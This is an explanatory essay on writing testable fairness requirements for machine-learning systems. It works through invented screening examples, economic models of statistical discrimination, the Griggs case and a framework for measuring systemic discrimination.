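# Fairness requirements for machine-learning systems: statistical discrimination, systemic discrimination and how to test for each

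## A screening model, its errors and what makes a requirement testable

A fairness requirement is a checkable statement of how a system must treat people of different groups. Machine-learning systems derive their rules from records of past cases rather than from a programmer. Employers use them to shortlist applicants, and lenders use them to approve credit. A fairness requirement's content should depend on the kind of discrimination its writers want to rule out. A decision-maker may judge a person by the averages of a group, or may pass on a disadvantage that began in some other decision.

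Some requirements fail because nobody could check them. Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, give the example of a loan approval system that must ensure applicants "are treated fairly regardless of their financial background". Suppose two people test the finished system. One finds that poorer applicants are approved less often than richer ones and reports a failure. The other looks only at applicants who would repay, finds that rich and poor are approved equally often, and reports a pass. The requirement doesn't define fair treatment precisely enough to determine which tester is right.

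Ramadan and colleagues point out that "financial background" might cover income, employment history or place of residence. Taken literally, the phrase would stop the lender from considering income, which would leave little basis for a decision. It also fits the law badly. The main US statute on lending discrimination, set out on the Department of Justice's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* page, covers race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, and it protects applicants whose income comes from public assistance. It does not list having little money. A lender could therefore satisfy the requirement on most readings and still break the statute, for instance by turning down married women.

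### What a testable criterion adds

The international standard on requirements, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need together with the constraints and conditions attached to it. The *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), adds that a requirement is an "agreed-to obligation". Of the qualities the guide lists for a good requirement, two matter most here. A requirement is unambiguous if all its intended readers can interpret it in only one way. It is verifiable if its wording allows someone to show, to the satisfaction of whoever must approve the system, that the system meets it. The loan sentence is not verifiable because it is ambiguous, and testers cannot measure "fairly" until somebody has picked a meaning for it.

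In InformIT's *Write a Requirement, not a Solution*, the requirements consultants Suzanne and James Robertson split a requirement into a description of what people want, a rationale for wanting it, and a "fit criterion", the measurement that lets a tester decide whether the delivered product matches. Their stock example, in O'Reilly's *Fit Criteria and Rationale*, is a length of rope. A tester can't check whether rope is "of a suitable size", but can measure whether it is 2 centimeters thick and 2 meters long. The loan requirement, "treated fairly", is only a description and has no fit criterion.

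A testable fairness requirement needs a quantity to measure, a limit that separates a pass from a fail, and a population in which to measure it. One way to rewrite the loan sentence is: "Among applicants in a calendar year whose income meets the lender's published minimum, the approval rate for women shall lie within five percentage points of the approval rate for men." The quantity is the approval rate, the limit is a five-point difference, and the population is everyone who applied that year and met the minimum income. The choice of population matters because the same system could pass among those applicants and fail among all applicants. The requirement allows a five-point difference because two groups of real people will almost never have exactly equal rates. For this sort of reason, INCOSE advises writers to avoid unachievable absolutes and asks for a range of values instead.

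In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether a program's behavior is correct. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) describes fairness testing as stating a fairness condition and then finding an oracle for it. The oracle for the rewritten loan requirement is a subtraction, but the original requirement has no oracle.

A testable requirement can still be the wrong one. The gap between women and men may not be the gap that should worry this lender, or the minimum income may itself be the problem. Engineers use "verification" for checking that a system meets its requirements and "validation" for checking that the requirements describe the system people wanted. Much of the dispute over fairness in machine learning is about validation. Precise wording does not end that dispute, but it does let the parties see what they disagree about.

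In *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025) analyzed 65 non-academic texts, such as blog posts and industry reports, and sorted the passages that define fairness requirements. Eighteen passages gave a general definition, such as non-discrimination or equal treatment. Only 8 gave a precise statistical criterion, such as equal chances of a favorable outcome across groups. The texts came from web searches, so the counts reflect public writing about fairness, and internal company specifications may differ.

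The explanation is a lack of agreement on which fairness measures to use. Dozens exist, according to *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, but *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) still counts fairness among the qualities without agreed definitions or measurement scales. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026) attributes the vagueness of many fairness requirements to the relevant knowledge being scattered across law, ethics and engineering. For other qualities, the explanation may be a lack of measures. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) notes that interpretability, roughly how well people can understand why a model gives its outputs, is hard to verify because it does not yet have measurements.

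### From inputs to a score to a decision

Most of the measures concern classifiers. A classifier is a program that uses facts an organization can observe about a person, called inputs or features, to guess something the organization cannot observe. In hiring, the inputs might be grades, past employment and a test result, and the classifier might guess whether the applicant would do the job well. To build a classifier, developers collect past cases for which they know both the inputs and the outcome, and a learning algorithm searches for a formula that reproduces the outcomes from the inputs.

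The formula usually produces a score first. In the ideal case the score for a person with inputs *x* is

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the share of people with those same inputs who truly have the trait (Y = 1 stands for having it). An applicant with a score of 0.7 belongs to a set of applicants who look alike on paper, and about 70% of them would do well. The score gives no clue as to which 70%. Real scores only approximate this ideal, because no employer has enough past cases to fill in every combination of inputs.

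A threshold then turns the score into a decision by selecting everyone who scores above it and rejecting the rest. *Classification* illustrates the two steps with the body mass index, a score computed without machine learning by dividing weight in kilograms by the square of height in meters. A clinic that treats everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes is using the index as a classifier, though not a very accurate one. The index also tends to be too high for tall people, so the errors fall unevenly on them even though the formula doesn't define them as a group.

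People choose the threshold according to what each kind of mistake costs them. If selecting an unsuitable applicant costs an employer *c* and rejecting a suitable one costs *d*, the expected cost for an applicant with score *r* is (1 − *r*)*c* if selected and *rd* if rejected. Selecting has the lower expected cost when *r* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *d*). With equal costs, the threshold is one half. If a bad hire costs three times as much as a missed good one, the threshold rises to 0.75, and the employer will reject a larger number of suitable people to avoid selecting unsuitable ones. The calculation leaves out the applicant's loss from a wrongful rejection unless the employer includes it in *d*.

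### A model that screens applicants for trainee jobs

The following example is used throughout, and all its figures are invented. An employer uses a model to screen 2,000 applicants for trainee jobs, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. An applicant counts as truly qualified if they would do the job well. A real employer never learns this about the people it rejects, so the example assumes it is known for every applicant.

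| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly qualified | 500 | 300 |
| – of these, selected | 400 | 240 |
| – of these, rejected | 100 | 60 |
| Not qualified | 500 | 700 |
| – of these, selected | 100 | 140 |
| – of these, rejected | 400 | 560 |
| All selected | 500 | 380 |

A "positive" here is a favorable decision, so a true positive is a qualified applicant whom the model selects and a false positive is an unqualified applicant whom it selects. According to *Classification*, however, "positive" commonly refers to the bad outcome in models that predict loan default, which swaps the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" and regularly confuses people.

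Five rates follow from the counts.

| Rate | How to calculate it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | truly qualified ÷ all applicants | 50% | 30% |
| Selection rate | all selected ÷ all applicants | 50% | 38% |
| True positive rate | qualified and selected ÷ truly qualified | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | unqualified and selected ÷ not qualified | 20% | 20% |
| Qualified share of those selected | qualified and selected ÷ all selected | 80% | 63% |

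The base rate describes the applicants and doesn't depend on the model's decisions, but the other four do. The true positive rate can easily be confused with the qualified share of those selected (also called the positive predictive value, or precision), because both have the same numerator, the number of qualified applicants selected, which is 240 in group B. The true positive rate divides this by the 300 qualified applicants and gives the chance that a qualified person from group B is selected. The qualified share divides it by the 380 selected applicants and gives the chance that a selected person from group B is qualified. In group A both rates are 80%, but only because the number of qualified applicants equals the number selected.

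Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 80% in both groups, but the kinds of mistake differ. Each group has 200 wrong decisions. In group A, 100 are qualified people turned away and 100 are unqualified people let in, while in group B the numbers are 60 and 140 respectively. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, which is a reason to keep the separate rates.

### Protected attributes and proxies

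Membership of group A or B represents a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity for which law or policy restricts differential treatment. Not every characteristic qualifies. An employer who rejected left-handed applicants would be acting arbitrarily, but *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the same textbook, argues that handedness would deserve special concern only if it broadly limited people's opportunities, as race and gender have done in many societies.

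Deleting the protected attribute from the inputs may still leave proxies for it, which are inputs that are not themselves protected but carry information about a protected attribute. A first name is a proxy for gender, and a neighborhood can be one for ethnicity. Ramadan and colleagues recount that in 2016 Amazon's software left some neighborhoods with African American communities out of a free-delivery service, although it made no explicit use of customers' ethnicity. A proxy can also come from another program's output. A bank may legitimately use nationality and place of birth in a model that scores the risk of money laundering. If it then feeds that score to a second model that sets credit limits, the second model receives some information about nationality.

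Ramadan and colleagues reserve the word proxy for data that correlate highly with a protected attribute. That definition is probably too narrow for machine learning, since many weak correlations can add up to a strong one, and an engineer who examined the inputs one at a time would then find no proxy among them. *Classification* gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. That correlation is useless for guessing one visitor's gender, but a whole browsing history contains many such hints. In a simple case, two groups are of equal size, and the inputs are independent of one another and normally distributed within each group, with averages that differ between the groups by a fifth of a standard deviation. The best guess from one such input puts 54% of people in the right group. With 100 inputs the figure is 84%,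 and with 400 it is about 98%.

An input can be a proxy and also be relevant to the decision. Income, for example, varies with age and also bears on whether someone can repay a loan. Finding a proxy in a model therefore does not by itself show that the lender should remove it. Whether to remove it depends largely on how the groups came to differ in that input.

In the trainee example, the gap between selection rates of 50% and 38% could come from how the employer's model treats applicants from group B. It could also come from what happened to those applicants at school or in earlier jobs.

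## Statistical discrimination: judging a person by group averages

A decision-maker practices statistical discrimination when it uses a person's group membership as evidence about a trait it cannot observe, and treats the person differently as a result. If the employer in the trainee example knows that the base rates are 50% in group A and 30% in group B, it has a reason to expect less of an applicant from group B, and may give different answers to two people whose applications are otherwise identical. The employer does not have to dislike anyone to do this. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes the decision-makers in these theories as ordinary profit-seekers, most of whom have limited information.

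Taste-based discrimination starts from dislike. Gary Becker analyzed it in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). In his analysis, employers know that Black and white workers are equally productive, but lose some satisfaction from each Black worker they hire. One way to distinguish this from statistical discrimination is to consider the effect of better information. Statistical discrimination may fade or vanish when the decision-maker can learn more about the person, according to *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), the report of a Computing Community Consortium workshop. A distaste for the person's group would remain even with that information.

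Competition also affects prejudice and statistical discrimination differently. Kenneth Arrow objected to Becker's theory of prejudice on the grounds that employers who turn away good workers give up profit, so unprejudiced rivals should eventually take over the market. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, describes an answer from Dan Black's 1995 model, in which finding a job takes time. If some employers refuse to hire Black workers, those workers have fewer alternatives and will accept lower pay, so even unprejudiced employers offer them less. Statistical discrimination can survive competition without such an explanation because it is profitable when the group averages are right.

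The theory goes back to Edmund Phelps's article *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972) and Arrow's *The Theory of Discrimination* (1973). Fang and Moro stress that the two works, though often cited together, explain inequality differently. Phelps takes a difference between the groups as given and asks how a rational employer would respond to it. Arrow shows how employers' expectations could create the difference.

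### The Phelps model

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, give the standard version of Phelps's model. Skill, *q*, follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) around the group's mean, *m*. The employer sees only a test score, *s*, which equals skill plus noise:

s = q + u

The noise, *u*, covers things like lucky guesses and bad nights' sleep. It averages zero and is independent of skill.

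The employer wants to know the average skill of people who score *s*. With normal distributions, that average lies on a straight line, and the line passes through the group mean, because people with an average score have average skill on average. The slope of the line is the covariance of skill and score divided by the variance of the score. Since noise is independent of skill, the covariance is simply the variance of skill. Calling the slope γ gives

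γ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u))

and the best estimate of a person's skill is m + γ(s − m), which rearranges to

estimate = (1 − γ) · m + γ · s.

Test theorists call γ the reliability of the test. It is 1 if the test is perfect, in which case the group mean doesn't affect the estimate, and 0 if the test is worthless, in which case everyone in the group gets the same estimate. For values in between, the employer adjusts each score toward the mean of the person's group, because an unusually high or low score is probably partly due to luck.

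In the first of two invented cases, the test is equally reliable for both groups (γ = 0.5), but the mean is 60 in group A and 50 in group B. In the second, both groups have a mean of 60, but the test is less reliable for group B (γ = 0.25) than for group A (γ = 0.5).

| Case | Test score | Estimate for group A | Estimate for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different means | 70 | 65 | 60 |
| Same mean, noisier test for B | 80 | 70 | 65 |
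| Same mean, noisier test for B | 40 | 50 | 55 |

When the group means differ, the employer reads a score of 70 as 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 70 = 65 for an applicant from group A and as 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 for one from group B. The five-point gap is the same at every score. An applicant from group B would need to score 80 to get a rating of 65.

Whether this counts as discrimination depends on whom one compares. Aigner and Cain say that it is not economic discrimination, which they define as unequal pay for equal productivity. People from group A who score 70 are more skilled on average than people from group B with the same score, so equal pay for equal scores would, in their view, discriminate against group A. They also acknowledge that, unless the test is perfect, the employer rates members of group B lower on average than members of group A at every level of true skill. For example, people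 whose true skill is 70 score 70 on average in both groups, but the employer rates them at 65 on average if they belong to group A and at 60 if they belong to group B.

If both groups have the same mean but the test is noisier for group B, the employer rates high scorers from group B lower, and low scorers higher, than people with the same scores from the other group. It attributes more of a group B score to chance, so it treats an 80 as 65 instead of 70, and a 40 as 55 instead of 50. Phelps mostly assumed that the test was more reliable for Black workers. Aigner and Cain thought the reverse more plausible, and cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students.

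The average estimate is 60 in both groups, so if the employer hired everyone and paid each person their estimated worth, the groups would earn the same on average. Onuchic separates individual-level discrimination, where people with the same score are treated differently, from group-level discrimination, where equally skilled groups get different results on average. The noisier test causes only individual-level discrimination as long as pay rises in a straight line with estimated skill.

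A hiring threshold changes that. Suppose skill has a standard deviation of 10 in both groups and the employer hires anyone it rates at 65 or more. An applicant from group A then needs a score of 70 and an applicant from group B a score of 80. About 24% of group A and 16% of group B reach the required score, although the two groups are identical in skill. With a threshold of 75, the employer hires about one in 60 applicants from group A and one in 740 from group B. With a threshold of 55, which is below the mean, it hires 84% of group B and 76% of group A. Aigner and Cain describe the same effect and note that it fits college admissions better than the labor market as a whole. Fang and Moro report a related result by Cornell and Welch (1996), in which the probability that the group with the more informative signals fills every job approaches one as the number of candidates per job grows.

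Aigner and Cain also considered employers who dislike uncertainty. The variance in skill that remains after the test is Var(q)(1 − γ), here 50 for group A and 75 for group B, so a cautious employer would pay group B less. They doubted that this could explain the real pay gap between Black and white workers with the same schooling, which they put at perhaps 10% to 30%. Large firms can spread the risk over many workers, and a large enough pay penalty would give someone a reason to develop a better test. They concluded that statistical theories probably explain little of the discrimination in labor markets.

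### Accurate and inaccurate averages

So far we have assumed that the employer knows the true group means. Aigner and Cain defend this assumption by arguing that an employer who persistently misjudged a group would lose money to rivals who judged it correctly. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2025), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, think mistaken beliefs are common enough to need their own category. Statistical discrimination is accurate if the decision-maker's beliefs about the groups are true and inaccurate if those beliefs are false. In both cases, the decision-maker infers skill from group membership.

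An outside observer can easily take such a mistake for prejudice. In the earlier example, groups A and B have means of 60 and 50. If the employer wrongly believes that group B's mean is 40, it reads a score of 70 from group B as 55, ten points below the 65 it gives group A. A researcher who knows the true means can explain five of those points as accurate statistical discrimination, but will attribute the other five to distaste if accurate beliefs and distaste are the only explanations considered. Bohren and colleagues demonstrate this misclassification in theory and in an experiment. In their review of empirical work on discrimination from 1990 to 2018, fewer than 7% of papers considered inaccurate beliefs.

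The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Bohren and colleagues found that inaccurate statistical discrimination decreased when they gave people correct information about the groups. The same information would not reduce discrimination that comes from distaste for a group or from an employer's already accurate beliefs.

Experience doesn't necessarily correct an employer's expectations, since the employer sees the performance only of people it hires. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2023) in which a firm must choose between two workers whose prospects are almost equal. In a job like research, where news about a worker is mostly good, the firm tries the slightly favored worker first, soon becomes less hopeful if no breakthrough comes, and then treats the two alike. In a job like flying a plane, where the news is mostly bad, the firm keeps the favored worker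 as long as nothing goes wrong. It may never learn anything about the other worker, so a negligible initial difference in expectations can lead to very different careers.

### Expectations that make themselves true

Even an accurate belief about a group may be accurate only because employers hold it. Arrow proposed this idea, and Coate and Loury (1993) developed it into a more precise model in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* In Fang and Moro's account of the model, everyone begins unqualified and can become qualified at some personal cost, such as the time and fees that training takes. This cost varies from person to person, but its distribution is the same in both groups. The employer can't see who has trained, so it uses applicants' test results and group membership to decide whom to put in a demanding, higher-paid job. It gains if the worker in that job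 is qualified and loses if the worker is not.

The employer's standard depends on π, the share of the group that it believes has trained. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an applicant with test result *t* is qualified is

π f(t) / (π f(t) + (1 − π) g(t)),

where f(t) is how likely the result is for a qualified person and g(t) how likely it is for an unqualified one. A lower π makes this probability lower for any uncertain result, so the employer demands a better result from that group. Applicants, for their part, compare the cost of training with its benefit, which is the extra pay multiplied by the difference that training makes to their chance of getting the job.

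Suppose the demanding job pays 10 units extra. Among qualified people, 40% get a clear pass on the test and 60% get an unclear result. Among unqualified people, 20% get an unclear result and 80% get a clear fail. In both groups, training costs at most 4 units for 30% of people, between 4 and 8 units for another 40%, and more than 8 units for the rest. The employer's costs are the same as in the earlier calculation, which gave a threshold of 0.75, so it appoints people who are more than 75% likely to be qualified.

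If the employer expects 70% of group A to have trained, a person from group A with an unclear result has an 87.5% chance of being qualified, which is high enough for the employer to hire them. Training therefore raises a person's chance of getting the job from 20% to 100%. That increase is worth 8 units, so the 70% of people whose training costs are no higher than 8 units decide to train. If the employer expects only 30% of group B to have trained, a person from group B with an unclear result has a 56% chance of being qualified, and the employer hires only people with a clear pass. Training now raises the chance of getting the job from zero to 40%, which is worth 4 units, and 30% of people train. The employer's expectations were correct for both groups, even though the groups were the same at the start.

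A member of group B cannot escape the stricter standard by training, because the employer will still demand a clear pass from anyone whose group it expects to be mostly unqualified. If the whole group and the employer could switch to the better outcome together, both would gain, and in this model group A would lose nothing. Fang and Moro show that this lack of conflict between the groups depends on fixed wages. When wages depend on the number of qualified workers, as in a later model by Moro and Norman (2004), more training in one group reduces the other group's incentive to train. Affirmative action may not solve the problem either, because Coate and Loury proved that it can lead to an outcome where employers correctly see two equally endowed groups as unequally productive.

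The model weakens a common defense of statistical discrimination, that the group averages are accurate. An employer's records could correctly show that 70% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, but they would not show that the gap existed before the employer began to act on it.

### How a trained model does the same thing

A machine-learning model can estimate the chance that an applicant is qualified, as Phelps's employer does, but it uses past cases instead of beliefs. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, give a hiring example. Half the men and half the women are qualified. A test gives the right answer for 80% of the men but only 60% of the women, so a man who passes has an 80% chance of being qualified and a woman who passes has a 60% chance. The employer gains 1 unit from hiring a qualified person and loses 2 from hiring an unqualified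 one, so hiring someone benefits it on average only if their chance of being qualified is above two thirds. The employer's best policy is therefore to hire every man who passes and no women.

A learning algorithm that has gender among its inputs will learn this rule even if nobody specifies it, because the rule fits the data and the costs. The discrimination is at least easy to find, since changing only the gender on an application changes the decision.

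If the employer deletes gender from the data, the algorithm can no longer separate men from women when the test result is the only other input. Among all applicants who pass, with equal numbers of men and women, 70% are qualified. That is above two thirds, so the employer hires everyone who passes, including the women. Deleting gender works here only because no other input remains. Suppose the model also has the hundred weak proxies described earlier, which together identify a person's group correctly 84% of the time but carry no other information about skill. Among applicants who pass, 63% of those whose inputs resemble women's are qualified, compared with 77% of those whose inputs resemble men's. The algorithm will use this difference because it improves the predictions, and the employer will again reject 84% of the women who pass, along with 16% of the men. In this example, any guess of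 gender that is right more than two times in three would bring the penalty back. Changing the gender on an application would not reveal the penalty, because the model no longer uses that entry.

Hinsch (2026) concludes in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that, because proxies are so abundant, it is futile to protect people by listing attributes that a model may not use. That seems about right for models with hundreds of inputs, but "futile" is too strong for a model with a few well-understood inputs, as the version with only a test result shows.

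Deleting group membership from a model's inputs can also hurt the people it should protect. Hinsch notes that women cause fewer traffic accidents than men on average but pay the same for car insurance where insurers are not allowed to consider gender. Patty and Penn quote an example from Chouldechova and Roth about college admissions, in which the majority group hires tutors, takes the test several times and reports only the best score, while the minority does neither. A minority applicant's score is then better evidence of ability than the same score from a majority applicant. A model without group membership, or some other sign of who had the extra attempts, cannot adjust for this difference.

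### The argument from treatment as an individual

Many people object to statistical discrimination even when the averages are true and the model is well built. Hinsch imagines a well-qualified young woman whose prospective employer hesitates to hire her because women leave leadership careers for family reasons more often than men do. She has never considered leaving. Her complaint is "Don't judge me by my group!" The CCC workshop likewise listed the failure to treat people as individuals as a concern separate from discrimination against groups. Set out in steps, the argument is:

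1. Decision-makers owe people treatment as individuals.
2. A decision-maker who judges a person by group averages withholds that treatment.
3. Such a decision-maker therefore wrongs the person, even when the averages are true.

Most of the dispute is over step 2. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that all prediction generalizes, including the kind that people regard as individual assessment. Aigner and Cain had made much the same point in a footnote, asking whether a test score is a person's "own" characteristic or refers to the group of people with that score. In the Phelps model, the estimate of 65 for an applicant who scores 70 is an average over everyone in group A with that score. An employer who ignored group membership would instead use the average of everyone who scored 70. An interviewer also relies on how people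 who gave similar answers have turned out. So if judging by averages always withholds individual treatment, nobody making a prediction can provide it, and step 1 requires something impossible.

A defender of the argument therefore needs an account of individual treatment that allows some generalizing. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *We Are All Different* (2011), considers the view that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information reasonably available, statistical or not. On this view, Phelps's employer treats the applicant as an individual by using both the test score and the group mean. An employer who used only the group mean would not, and one who deliberately ignored group membership would be using less information about the applicant. Step 2 is then false of careful statistical discrimination. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts this result, even though people usually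 invoke individual treatment against the practice.

On this view, decision-makers must still use the information reasonably available to them. Hinsch, too, locates the problem less in probabilistic reasoning than in the information it starts from, and more information often costs little to collect. With the noisier test, three independent tests of each group B applicant would be as reliable as one test of a group A applicant. An employer that could afford the extra tests but chose to rely on the group mean would struggle to claim that it had used the information reasonably available.

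Benjamin Eidelson's account in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) comes closer to what the young woman seems to mean. On this account, treating people as individuals means giving reasonable weight to available, relevant evidence of how they have used their autonomy to shape their lives. It also means not judging their choices in a way that disparages their capacity to choose. The employer who assumes that a woman will leave is predicting her choice. If the employer gives no weight to what she has done with her career so far, step 2 is true, however accurate the employer's figures. If the employer weighs her record properly and also takes some account of her sex, step 2 may well be false. So only some uses of group averages fail to treat people as individuals in Eidelson's sense. A screening model risks failing in this way whenever the evidence of a person's choices is in a form that its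 developers did not collect.

Step 1 is open to question. Hinsch points out that charging young drivers higher premiums does not count as unjustified age discrimination, although careful young drivers pay for the accidents of careless ones. Perhaps insurers owe young drivers individual treatment, but the cost of providing it outweighs that duty. Or perhaps the duty is weaker when the burden is small and temporary. People are young only for a while, but most keep the same sex and ethnicity for life and so face the same generalizations repeatedly.

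The argument therefore supports a duty to gather and weigh better evidence more strongly than it supports a ban on using sex or ethnicity. The case for a ban is stronger when it rests on consequences. Schauer, who defended generalization in principle, still thought there were good reasons to restrict accurate generalizations about race. The Coate and Loury model provides one such reason, because it shows that acting on a true average can keep it true. Hinsch adds that a woman can find work elsewhere if one biased employer rejects her, but not if nearly every employer does. This matters more when employers use software. The CCC report warns that errors that might once have been one recruiter's quirk become systematic at the scale of automated screening.

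## Systemic discrimination: disadvantage carried over from other decisions

Systemic discrimination is the part of a disparity in one decision that comes from discrimination in other decisions. It can arise even when the decision-maker ignores group membership. The best-known legal example is the U.S. Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which thirteen Black employees challenged the rules for moving between departments at a power plant in Draper, North Carolina. Until 1965 the company had openly confined Black workers to its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the four all-white departments. When the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect, the company dropped that restriction but required a high school diploma for transfers out of Labor. Soon afterwards it let existing employees without a diploma qualify by passing two general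 aptitude tests.

The diploma rule did not mention race and gave Black and white workers with diplomas the same right to transfer. But in the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The Court connected the company's results to the inferior education Black people had long received in segregated schools. The tests had a similar effect. In another case, 58% of white candidates passed a set of tests that included the same two, compared with 6% of Black candidates.

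The rule also shut out people who could do the work. White employees hired before the diploma requirement were still performing well and being promoted without one. The company had never studied whether diplomas or test scores predicted performance, and a vice president testified only that the company expected them to improve the workforce in general. The lower courts found no intention to discriminate, and the company paid two thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company, because the Act also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". US disparate impact law grew out of that ruling. The Court added that the Act does not guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications, so the outcome depended on what counted as a qualification. The company treated Black and white workers alike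 if they had the same schooling, but not if they had the same ability to do the job.

### A system of linked decisions

Economists have mostly studied direct discrimination, in which a decision-maker treats people differently when the only difference it sees between them is group membership. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) offers a framework that also covers cases like Griggs. An earlier version of the paper classifies Griggs as systemic discrimination with no direct discrimination.

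The framework treats society as a network of decisions. In each one, someone evaluates a person based on their group and other information, then takes an action such as giving a grade, hiring or lending. The action can change what the person can do, or what their record shows, by the time the next decision-maker evaluates them. An expected decision can also affect an earlier one. For example, a defense lawyer who expects a discriminatory jury may settle for a plea deal.

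A researcher first picks the decision to study, then which other decisions to include. The second choice determines the reference qualification, the measure by which two people count as equally qualified when the researcher compares their outcomes. This measure sums up what people bring from outside the included decisions. For example, a researcher who studies promotion and includes entry-level hiring but not schooling takes people's schooling as given and counts only the disadvantage they pick up after it.

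Bohren and colleagues illustrate the choice with a hypothetical clinic. A nurse interviews each patient about personal and family history and writes a file. A physician reads the file, talks briefly with the patient, and decides whether to recommend screening for colorectal cancer. Three economists want to know whether the physician's recommendations discriminate by race.

The first economist recruits comparable white and Black patients and gives them identical files and identical scripts for talking to the physician. This economist finds that white patients are somewhat less likely to get a recommendation and reports discrimination against them. The second gives patients identical scripts for talking to the nurse and the physician, but lets the nurses write the files. White patients are slightly more likely to get a recommendation, because nurses describe the same history in more serious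 language when the patient is white. The third tests a representative set of patients for cancer after their appointments and compares those with the same cancer status. White patients are much more likely to get a recommendation. Earlier generations of Black patients' families had less contact with doctors, so Black patients less often know whether their parents or grandparents had cancer, and their files are less informative.

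All three results can be true of the same clinic because each economist uses a different reference qualification. The first uses the completed file, the second uses what the patient tells the nurse, and the third uses whether the patient has cancer. The physician seems to know that the nurses' notes are slanted and corrects for it a little, which is why the first study finds a gap in the opposite direction. An administrator who read only that study might tell the physician to stop favoring Black patients, which would make the overall disparity worse.

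### The definitions in symbols

Let *s* stand for everything the decision-maker sees about a person apart from their group, and let D(g, s) be the decision for a person from group *g* with information *s*. It could be 1 for selection and 0 for rejection, or an amount such as a wage. Direct discrimination occurs at *s* if

D(A, s) ≠ D(B, s).

The other two definitions compare averages among people with the same reference qualification, *y*. Let M(r, g, y) be the average decision that people from group *g* with qualification *y* would get if the decision-maker applied the rule it uses for group *r*. In reality each group faces its own rule, so total discrimination is

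T(y) = M(A, A, y) − M(B, B, y).

Systemic discrimination is what remains of this gap when both groups face the same rule. With group A's rule it is

S(y) = M(A, A, y) − M(A, B, y).

The difference between T and S is M(A, B, y) − M(B, B, y), which compares the two rules on the same people, those in group B. This difference is the average direct discrimination they face, so total discrimination is the sum of a systemic part and a direct part.

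An example with invented figures shows how the sum works. Nurses give each patient a risk score of low, medium or high. Among patients who report the same history, 20% of white patients score low, 20% medium and 60% high. For Black patients, the figures are 40%, 30% and 30%. Physicians screen white patients if their score is medium or high, but screen Black patients only if their score is high.

| Share screened | With white patients' scores | With Black patients' scores |
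|---|---|---|
| Under the rule for white patients | 80% | 60% |
| Under the rule for Black patients | 60% | 30% |

The total gap is 80 − 30 = 50 points. If physicians applied the white patients' rule to everyone, a gap of 20 points would remain, so 20 points are systemic and the other 30 are direct. If they instead applied the Black patients' rule to everyone, the gap would be 30 points, as the bottom row shows, so 30 points are systemic and 20 are direct. The two splits are equally valid, and Bohren and colleagues also offer their average.

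Biased inputs produce systemic discrimination only if they change later decisions. If the nurses' bias only lowered some Black patients' scores from high to medium, and physicians screened everyone with either score, the bias would not change anyone's treatment.

There are two extreme choices of reference qualification. At one extreme, a researcher includes only the decision under study and compares people with identical information, so total discrimination equals direct discrimination. At the other, the researcher includes every decision in society and assumes that the groups did not differ at the outset, so the whole raw gap counts as discrimination. The common statistical fairness criteria also correspond to choices of reference qualification. Requiring equal selection rates treats everyone as equally qualified, while requiring equal error rates compares people whose actual outcomes are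 the same.

### The trainee jobs again

In the trainee example, suppose that 500 people in each group had the aptitude for the work when they left school, but needed a preparatory course to become qualified. All 500 in group A got a place. In group B, 300 got a place, and the college turned the other 200 away because of their group, so they are now unqualified. The employer's model doesn't use group membership, and it uses proxies for group membership only as far as they bear on the job. It gives identical applications the same decision. As before, it selects 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups.

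| Applicants who had the aptitude | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and selected | 400 of 500 | 240 of 300 |
| Refused training but selected | none refused | 40 of 200 |
| All selected | 400 of 500 (80%) | 280 of 500 (56%) |

With aptitude as the reference qualification, total discrimination is 24 points. None of it is direct, since the model applies the same rule to both groups. If the college had admitted the 200, the model would have selected 160 of them instead of 40. Those 120 missing selections, out of 500 people, account for all 24 points.

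The same model shows a different gap under other reference qualifications. Among applicants who are qualified today, it selects 80% of each group, so the gap is zero. Among all applicants, the selection rates are 50% and 38%, a gap of 12 points. This is the average of a 24-point gap among the half of applicants who had the aptitude and a zero gap among the other half, of whom the model selects 100 out of 500 in each group. An employer that checked only currently qualified applicants would conclude that its model was fair. That conclusion would be correct for the employer's own rule, but the check would not test the college's rule.

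Long careers can hide a disparity in the same way. Onuchic points out that in the Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici model, the source of the pilot example, workers with the same track record always get the same treatment after the first moment. An observer who compared such workers later would find no discrimination and miss the effect of the firm's first choice.

### Lost evidence and lost skill

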